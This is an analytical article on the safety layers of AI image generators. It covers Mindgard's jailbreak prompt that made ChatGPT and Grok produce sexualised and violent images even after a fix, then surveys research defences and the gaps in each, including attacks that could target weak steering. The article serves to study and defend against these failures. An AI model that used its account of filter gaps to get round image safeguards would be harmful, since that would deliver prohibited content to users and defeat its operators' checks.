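In June 2026 Mindgard, a British AI security company, told the BBC that an innocent-looking prompt could make ChatGPT produce sexualised pictures and scenes of graphic violence. OpenAI replied that it had several layers of protection and had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt" (The News International, *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts*, 2026). According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), the company described those layers as automated moderation combined with human review.

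Mindgard's researchers said that small changes to the prompt still produced disturbing pictures despite the new safeguards, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026). Graphic Online's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* includes a redacted picture that Mindgard made after OpenAI said it had dealt with the prompt.

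The prompt never explicitly asked for sexual or violent content, so it isn't surprising that it got past a text check. DALL·E 3 had the same problem years earlier with the picnics and surprised faces. An image check is supposed to catch this case, but the pictures were delivered, so any image check that was running let them through.

The reason is less clear. The monitor may have failed to recognise the content, or recognised it and scored it just below the blocking threshold. It may have received the innocent prompt along with the picture and given the picture a lower score because of it, which would make the prompt a common cause of failure in both layers. Or the policy may have allowed some of the pictures. InternetUA notes that OpenAI makes exceptions to its rules on erotic and very violent content for certain educational, historical, artistic and news purposes.

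OpenAI's reply described a safeguard against a "type of prompt", which suggests a change to the text check. If the company had updated the picture check to recognise these images, rewording the prompt should have made little difference, because the pictures would have shown much the same content. Mindgard's continued success therefore suggests that the picture check was still weak on this material. This is only an inference from a one-sentence statement, and the later pictures may have differed from the earlier ones.

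In July the same prompt also worked on Grok, the chatbot from SpaceXAI, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). The researchers chose this prompt because it had already worked on ChatGPT, and there is no published count of the prompts that worked on one product and failed on the other. Without that count, nobody can say whether the two products fail on the same prompts more often than chance would predict. A shared weakness is plausible, though, because prompts transfer between language-model filters from different companies.

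News reports of this kind also don't give the number of attempts. At the rate in OpenAI's April test (0.87% of prompts in standard mode), someone who tried 100 such prompts would have a 58% chance of getting at least one prohibited picture. A few shocking examples could come from a pipeline that nearly always works or from one that fails every time on a certain kind of request. Mindgard's prompt seems closer to the second case, because the researchers could use it repeatedly.

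### A failed layer, a missing layer or a permissive policy

When an image product returns a picture that looks prohibited, every active safety layer let it through. If the company advertises three layers, an outsider can't tell from the picture alone whether all three failed together. Only one may have been running. The operator may have switched off the picture check for a fast mode, or never installed it for image editing. Or all three layers may have worked correctly under rules that permit the picture.

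During the Brennan Center's tests, Grok replied, "Election disinformation isn't listed in disallowed activities." A chatbot's account of its own instructions isn't a reliable record of company policy, but if this one is accurate, no safety layer failed when Grok produced election fakes, because the company had not set the layers up to block them. In that case, adding another filter with the same policy would not have helped, however different its design.

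The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, found equally large differences in 2025. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, it asked six image and video generators to show fifteen public figures at the scene of a protest. Grok was the most permissive, with "anything goes", while OpenAI's video app Sora was highly restricted. ChatGPT's image generator allowed about half of the figures, including JD Vance and Kamala Harris. A tester who counted each of these pictures as a safety failure would give Grok a very high joint miss rate, but that rate would measure the companies' rules rather than how well their safety layers enforced them.

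A permissive policy also creates a correlation between the layers' misses in test data. Suppose a tester considers 1,000 requests harmful, but the company's policy allows 100 of them. Both layers pass those 100, as intended. On the other 900, the prompt filter misses 20% and the output classifier misses 10%, independently, so both miss 18. The tester records 280 misses by the filter, 190 by the classifier and 118 by both, compared with the 53 expected if the misses were independent. The phi coefficient is 0.37, although the layers fail independently on the requests they were meant to block.

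Outsiders can partly separate these explanations by asking for the same content in different ways. If a product refuses a plain request for a picture but delivers it for an indirect one, its rules presumably prohibit the picture, and at least one layer can recognise the plain wording. If it delivers the picture however people ask, a permissive policy or a missing layer is more likely. The Mindgard case is harder to classify this way because the pictures varied and the prompt did not specify them.

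The remedy depends on why the pipeline produced the image. If a safety layer failed, it needs better training or a different design. If a layer was missing, the company needs to install it. If the policy permits the image, the company has to decide whether the policy should.

### What refusals reveal

Most image products refuse requests with a general message that doesn't show which safety layer acted. In the forum thread *Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (nano-banana) Safety Filtering Problem*, a developer who goes by TKR_Josh reported that Google's image model still returned stock refusals with all the adjustable safety filters switched off, sometimes after text saying it would make the picture. None of the refusals quoted in the thread gives a reason. They might have come from the model's own training or from a filter that developers can't switch off. Another user wondered whether copyrighted material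 had triggered the refusal.

OpenAI's developer interface can return more specific error messages. One quoted in *API Issue*, a thread on the company's developer forum, gives the category of the violation as sexual and the moderation stage as "output". So the earlier checks had let the request through, and the pipeline had generated a picture before blocking it. The developer complained that the same requests succeeded in ChatGPT. If so, the two routes to the model have different layers or settings, and people can't judge the safety of one by testing the other.

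Error messages like this one let an outsider measure how often the image layer catches what the prompt layer misses, which is what an operator most needs to know about a second layer. Suppose someone had sent the prompts behind OpenAI's 685 violating pictures through such an interface, and the same pictures had come out. The sender would have received 529 refusals from the prompt layer, 129 from the image layer and 27 pictures. The image layer would therefore have caught 129 of the 156 cases that reached it, or 83%.

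But the sender couldn't calculate phi, because that requires the image layer's results on the 529 cases that the prompt layer had already stopped, and there would be no pictures to check in those cases. The image layer's 89% on these cases is known only because OpenAI generated the pictures anyway.

The company's ordinary logs would also normally lack the last layer's verdict on requests that the first layer blocks. They could show which layers were active for a given request, what text the image model received after any rewriting, how each check scored its input, and which version of the policy applied. That would be enough to tell whether the Mindgard pictures got through because a check misjudged them, a check was missing or the policy allowed them. To get the missing verdicts, the company has to turn off the blocking in a controlled test and produce prohibited pictures on purpose, which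 would be unlawful for some kinds of content.

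## Trials of defences meant to cover each other's gaps

Some researchers have tried to design safety layers that make up for each other's weaknesses, either by having one layer repair what another has flagged or by adding a check at a point in the pipeline that had none. The benefit depends on whether the new layer catches cases the others miss, whether it shares a network or a policy with them, and how well it withstands an attacker who knows about it. Few published trials cover all three factors.

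### Rewriting risky prompts

In *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues describe VALOR, a pipeline that detects risky prompts, rewrites them and checks the resulting image. One detector looks for words on a list. Another converts the prompt to a vector and flags it if the vector is close to that of any stored unsafe phrase. A third flags the prompt only if it is close to both a set of sensitive places, such as a parliament, and a set of unsuitable acts, such as pole dancing. VALOR treats a prompt as risky if any detector flags it. It also analyses the prompt's grammar to find prohibited things that are negated, because a generator asked for a ban on nudity may draw nudity.

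In VALOR, a language model then rewrites the risky prompt, following different instructions for explicit content, offensive combinations and negations. VALOR uses the new prompt only if it passes a further check. If an image checker finds the resulting picture unsafe, VALOR adds a phrase asking for a respectful illustration and generates again. The published procedure does not check this second picture.

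With Stable Diffusion 1.4, VALOR raised the share of safe pictures from 83.2% to 99.6% on prompts from 4chan, and from 67.9% to 92.7% on sexual prompts from I2P. RECE, a single concept-erasure method, reached 92.9% on the I2P prompts, so VALOR's longer pipeline was no safer on those prompts by this measure. But VALOR did less damage to ordinary pictures. On everyday captions, its CLIP score equalled the original model's 24.65, while RECE's was 23.40.

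The ablations, which remove one part at a time, show that the three detectors overlap heavily. On a set of prompts about social norms, the full system missed 11.2% of the unsafe ones. It missed 13.5% without the word list, 16.6% without the stored phrases and 12.7% without the detector of places and acts. These increases total 9.2 percentage points, so only one detector caught 9.2% of the unsafe prompts. The full system caught 88.8%, which means at least two detectors caught about 80%.

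That estimate is rough because the reported false alarm rates are inconsistent. Removing a detector can't add false alarms when any one detector can flag a prompt, yet the rate rose from 6.5% to 8.5% without the third detector. In the paper's main results, the same combination of models had no false alarms on this task.

The detectors also made little difference to the pictures. With all three, 96.8% of the pictures were safe, compared with 97.3% when VALOR skipped detection and rewrote every prompt. Most of the safety improvement evidently comes from the rewriting, and the detectors mainly keep harmless prompts from being rewritten. None of the ablations removes the image check, so they don't show whether it catches unsafe pictures that the rewriting misses. The detectors and the image check share one set of safety rules. VALOR removed at least 98% of the unsafe content on four sets of adversarial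 prompts, but these came from earlier attacks and nobody had tuned them against VALOR.

### SafeGuider's recogniser and its steering

SafeGuider, a system by Qi and colleagues, uses the same safety score to screen prompts and to revise them. Its recogniser classifies a vector from the generator's own text encoder and gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1. Prompts that score above 0.5 go straight to the generator. For the rest, a search drops words from the prompt until the encoding scores at least 0.8, while keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original. The generator then makes the image from the new encoding.

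The paper's main result, a maximum attack success rate of 5.48%, is the share of sexual prompts from I2P that the recogniser missed. It doesn't measure the full system, which steers image generation for the other 94.52% instead of blocking them. Across these prompts, the full system removed 83.3% of the nudity that a detector found in the original model's pictures. Users get a picture rather than a refusal, but some nudity gets through that blocking would have stopped.

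The steering can't catch what the recogniser misses, because it runs only on prompts the recogniser has flagged. It also uses the recogniser's score as its target, so if the recogniser wrongly scores some wording highly, the search may choose that wording and treat the prompt as repaired.

Unlike most of these trials, this one included an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. Adaptive attacks raised the success rate on one set of prompts from 0.46% to at most 1.84%. These percentages are consistent with one success in 218 prompts before and four after. Sharing an encoder with the generator helped the defence, because prompts that got past the recogniser also tended to lose their harmful meaning for the generator.

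But an attack counted as successful only if the prompt got past the recogniser. In the full system, a flagged prompt still produces an image, and with the original version of these prompts the steering failed to remove about 17% of the nudity. An attacker could therefore ignore the recogniser and look for prompts that the steering corrects poorly, and the 1.84% figure doesn't cover such attacks.

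A later test by another team may be less favourable to SafeGuider. *AEGIS* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, lists four values for SafeGuider between 0.07 and 0.37 in one comparison. If these are attack success rates, which the paper defines as the share of generated pictures that a detector judged unsafe, then 7% to 37% of the pictures were judged unsafe.

The false alarm rate also depends on the test prompts. SafeGuider's recogniser flagged only 0.15% and 0.70% of harmless prompts in two sets of ordinary photo captions, but at least 94.5% of the I2P prompts. Jin and colleagues relabelled I2P and judged 36% of it harmless or irrelevant to image safety. If both teams used the same prompts, the recogniser must have flagged at least five in six of that 36%. It may have learned to recognise the style of such collections as well as their content.

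### Checking the picture while it forms

An unfinished picture looks mostly like noise, but the model's prediction at each step implies a rough version of the finished one. For many newer generators, *InGuard* gives the formula

estimated clean latent = current latent + (1 − t) × v

where t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished latent, and v is the direction of change that the model predicts. A layer that checks this estimate can act before generation ends.

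Sakurai, Yan and Xu (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates*, use such estimates to steer. Their method, T2S2, turns the estimate into a picture, encodes it with CLIP and computes

penalty = Σ max(0, cos(estimated picture, concept i) − 0.19)

where the sum runs over the stored vectors of the prohibited concepts. If the penalty rises above zero within the first 10 of 28 steps, T2S2 adjusts the encoded prompt to reduce it and restarts from the same noise. The stronger of two standard settings allows five such rounds.

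On one set of adversarial prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, this setting reduced the share of pictures flagged for nudity from 72.8% to 5.4%. On I2P the share fell from 9.7% to 3.2%. The detector also flagged bare feet, bellies and armpits, so these rates overstate how many pictures most people would call nude. An erasure method trained against adversarial prompts reduced the share on the first set to 1.3%, but it damaged ordinary pictures more (FID of 44.6, compared with 12.9 for T2S2).

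T2S2 checks the picture at a new point in the pipeline, but its penalty has almost the same form as the score in Stable Diffusion's safety checker, and it uses the CLIP model whose text network encodes the prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its concept list for nudity contains only the word "nudity". Sakurai and colleagues attribute some of the missed violations, and some of the needless changes to harmless pictures, to the limits of CLIP, whose ambiguity "is directly inherited by the steering objective". An operator who adds T2S2 to a pipeline with a CLIP-based checker may therefore bring back a shared cause of failure.

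It is unknown how often that happens, because the diagnosis rests on selected examples. Other failures had different causes, such as unsafe content that became visible only late in generation. Sakurai and colleagues suggest replacing CLIP with a stronger vision-language model or several encoders. Rerunning the failed prompts with a different encoder would be a good test of their explanation. All the prompts came from existing collections, so the trial doesn't show what an attacker could do by targeting T2S2 itself.

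Making the same layer cover more content can also weaken it and worsen ordinary images. When nudity was the only prohibited concept, T2S2 at one setting let nudity through on 23% of the adversarial prompts. After the researchers added two cartoon characters and Picasso's style, that rose to 34%, and the FID on ordinary captions rose from 13.0 to 27.2. They suggest that the constraints interfere with each other because fewer pictures are far enough from every concept at once.

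InGuard's prompt classifier blocks the worst prompts and sends less severe ones to a component that steers their encoding away from 34 stored terms. A risky prompt that the classifier grades as harmless therefore gets past both. The mid-generation check uses a different network, an image classifier that began with weights learned from ordinary labelled photographs. It reads the estimated latent directly and halts generation if it finds a risk. This check covers every request that reaches the generator, so unlike the steering, it can catch risks that the prompt classifier misses.

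The prompt classifier and the mid-generation check are separate networks trained on the same collection of prompts, so they enforce the same policy. The collection covers pornography, gore and five cartoon characters. A fake election photograph, for example, is outside the scope of every layer.

On that collection's test prompts, InGuard had a safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8% across five generators, which matched or exceeded that of a conventional pairing of a separate prompt filter and image classifier. It also disturbed 57.5% to 73.5% fewer harmless requests than the conventional pairing. Connecting the layers seems to have reduced disruption to legitimate users more than it reduced the number of misses.

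### Testing a layer on what another defence missed

Most of these trials compare a new defence with older ones. Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues (2026), in *DiSCO*, instead added their defence to four existing ones and measured what happened to the prompts that had defeated the existing defences. When a detector finds a picture unsafe, DiSCO adds words to the prompt, generates draft pictures, and uses CLIP to choose the drafts most like 25 safe examples and least like 25 unsafe ones, all labelled by people.

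| Defence on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Unsafe pictures before DiSCO | Unsafe pictures with DiSCO | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 46.2% | 31% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 40.7% | 23.0% | 43% |
| SAFREE (steering) | 28.3% | 12.6% | 55% |
| ESD (fine-tuning) | 11.7% | 4.8% | 59% |
| RECE (editing) | 12.7% | 4.0% | 68% |

The reductions are larger when DiSCO runs behind another defence than when it runs alone, and the researchers conclude that it complements the others. Chance could also explain the difference, because DiSCO ran only on prompts that had just produced an unsafe picture, and some of those would have produced a safe one on a second attempt anyway. A defended generator probably has more of these borderline prompts, since the defence has already dealt with the ones that produce unsafe pictures every time.

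The paper includes a control for this effect, using 340 prompts that had all produced unsafe pictures without a defence. Adding random words reduced the unsafe share to 73.2%, and DiSCO's search reduced it to 63.1%, so nearly three quarters of the improvement came without any search. Running the same control with RECE or ESD in place would show how much DiSCO contributes there.

NudeNet, the detector that triggers DiSCO, also judges the final picture. If NudeNet misses an unsafe picture, DiSCO never runs and the evaluation counts the picture as safe. Withholding every picture that NudeNet flagged would have scored 0% on the same measure. DiSCO's benefit is that the user gets a picture instead of a refusal. The main tests used prompts released with earlier attacks, so they don't measure resistance to an attacker who knew about DiSCO.

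SafePatch, described in *Beyond the Safety Tax* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2025), shares more with the generator. It is a trainable copy of part of the generator's network, so it starts with the same learned associations, and it uses the same text encoder. It adds a correction to each noise estimate while the original network stays unchanged. SafePatch reduced unsafe pictures on I2P from 27% to 7%, but Meng and colleagues used NudeNet to help select safe training pictures and also to help score the results. They tested SafePatch by itself, so the results don't show whether it would catch another layer's misses.

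### Judging the prompt and the picture together

Some checks receive both the prompt and the finished picture. *SPOT* (2026) instructs a vision-language model to treat the picture as the primary evidence and use the prompt to interpret ambiguous images. If a blurred or partly hidden picture might be unsafe, the model must label it unsafe. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) also gives a vision-language model both inputs, and has it rewrite the prompt if the picture is unsafe. In one example, a prompt for a cute puppy has produced a violent scene, and the model changes the prompt to a puppy playing in the park.

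Treating the picture as the primary evidence reduces the risk that a misleading prompt also sways the final check, but doesn't remove it. An operator could judge the picture once without the prompt and once with it, and block it if either verdict is unsafe. The prompt could then only make a block more likely, but this would require a second judgment and cause more false alarms. Comparing the two verdicts would also show how often the prompt misleads the model.

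### Checking the whole conversation

All these designs start from a single prompt. The text filters in the VisionFlow experiment checked one message at a time, whereas a filter on the combined text would have received the whole request. A message filter and a conversation filter might be less likely to miss the same requests, because the conversation filter has information that the message filter lacks.

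Existing filters may not extend easily to conversations. CLIP's text encoder accepts only 77 tokens, so a long exchange wouldn't fit into SafeGuider's recogniser as tested. InGuard's classifier averages the vectors of all the words, so a few harmful words could have little effect on the average of a long conversation. A language model could read the whole exchange, but if another language model already checks each message, the two may make the same mistakes. A filter that misreads a harmless message early in a conversation might also block every later request. A trial would need harmless conversations as well as harmful ones to measure these false alarms.

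### The cost to harmless requests

The drawbacks of an extra layer fall largely on harmless users. The published figures come from different tests, so they give only a rough idea of each design's drawbacks.

| Design | Harmless requests affected | Quality of ordinary pictures | Time or computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALOR | 0% to 6.6% wrongly flagged, depending on the models | CLIP score unchanged at 24.65 | 0.6 to 2.5 seconds more per prompt |
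| SafeGuider | 0.15% to 0.70% of captions wrongly flagged | CLIP score unchanged at 28.41 | About 12 seconds more, on top of 65 |
| T2S2 | Some harmless styles and objects suppressed | CLIP score from 25.9 to 25.3 | About 1.9 seconds in total for captions, up to 7.1 for adversarial prompts |
| DiSCO | Runs only after a detector flags a picture | CLIP score down 4.7% to 5.6% if applied to every prompt | 180 draft pictures per flagged prompt |
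| InGuard | 57.5% to 73.5% fewer disturbed than with separate filters | – | Saves at least half the generation steps when it halts a picture |
| SafePatch | – | CLIP score from 31.3 to 31.5 | Extra computation, not quantified |

Since one false alarm is enough to block a harmless request, false alarms add up with every extra layer. If layer i wrongly flags a share fᵢ of harmless requests, and the false alarms are independent, the share that the stack blocks is

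1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)

Five layers that each wrongly flag 3% would together block 14.1%. If they all flagged the same requests, they would block only 3%.

Safety layers that miss different harmful content usually respond to different signs of harm. Each sign also appears in some harmless content, so the layers tend to raise false alarms on different content too. For example, a word list may block a request for bridesmaid dresses in "nude tones", while an image classifier allows the dresses but blocks a photograph of sunbathers.

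Because most requests are harmless, an added layer can block many more harmless requests than harmful ones. The filter and classifier in the earlier example let through 56 of every 1,000 harmful requests and wrongly block 8.8% of harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the operator adds a layer that catches 70% of the harmful requests that still get through and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones that do, then in a million requests the new layer stops about 39 more prohibited pictures and blocks about 9,100 more harmless requests. That may be worthwhile for images of child abuse, but probably not for cartoon characters.

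An operator can reduce false alarms by blocking a request only when at least two layers flag it, rather than when any one does. With three independent layers that each wrongly flag 3% of harmless requests and miss 15% of harmful ones, this rule cuts the false alarm rate from 8.7% to 0.3% but raises the miss rate from 0.3% to 6.1%.

Rewriting and steering make a false alarm less disruptive because the user still gets a picture, though it may not be the one they asked for. SPOT's rewriting instructions require a "bright, cheerful, colorful, and relaxed scene" suitable for very young children, even if this changes the original mood. Someone who wanted a gloomy illustration for a ghost story would get a cheerful one, and a count of refusals wouldn't include this false alarm.

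One layer's repair can also trigger another layer. The words DiSCO adds occasionally introduce figures common in the generator's training data, such as the Minions, the yellow cartoon characters. InGuard's test policy prohibits five characters, including the Minions, so a pipeline with both layers could remove the nudity from a picture and then block the picture for copyright.
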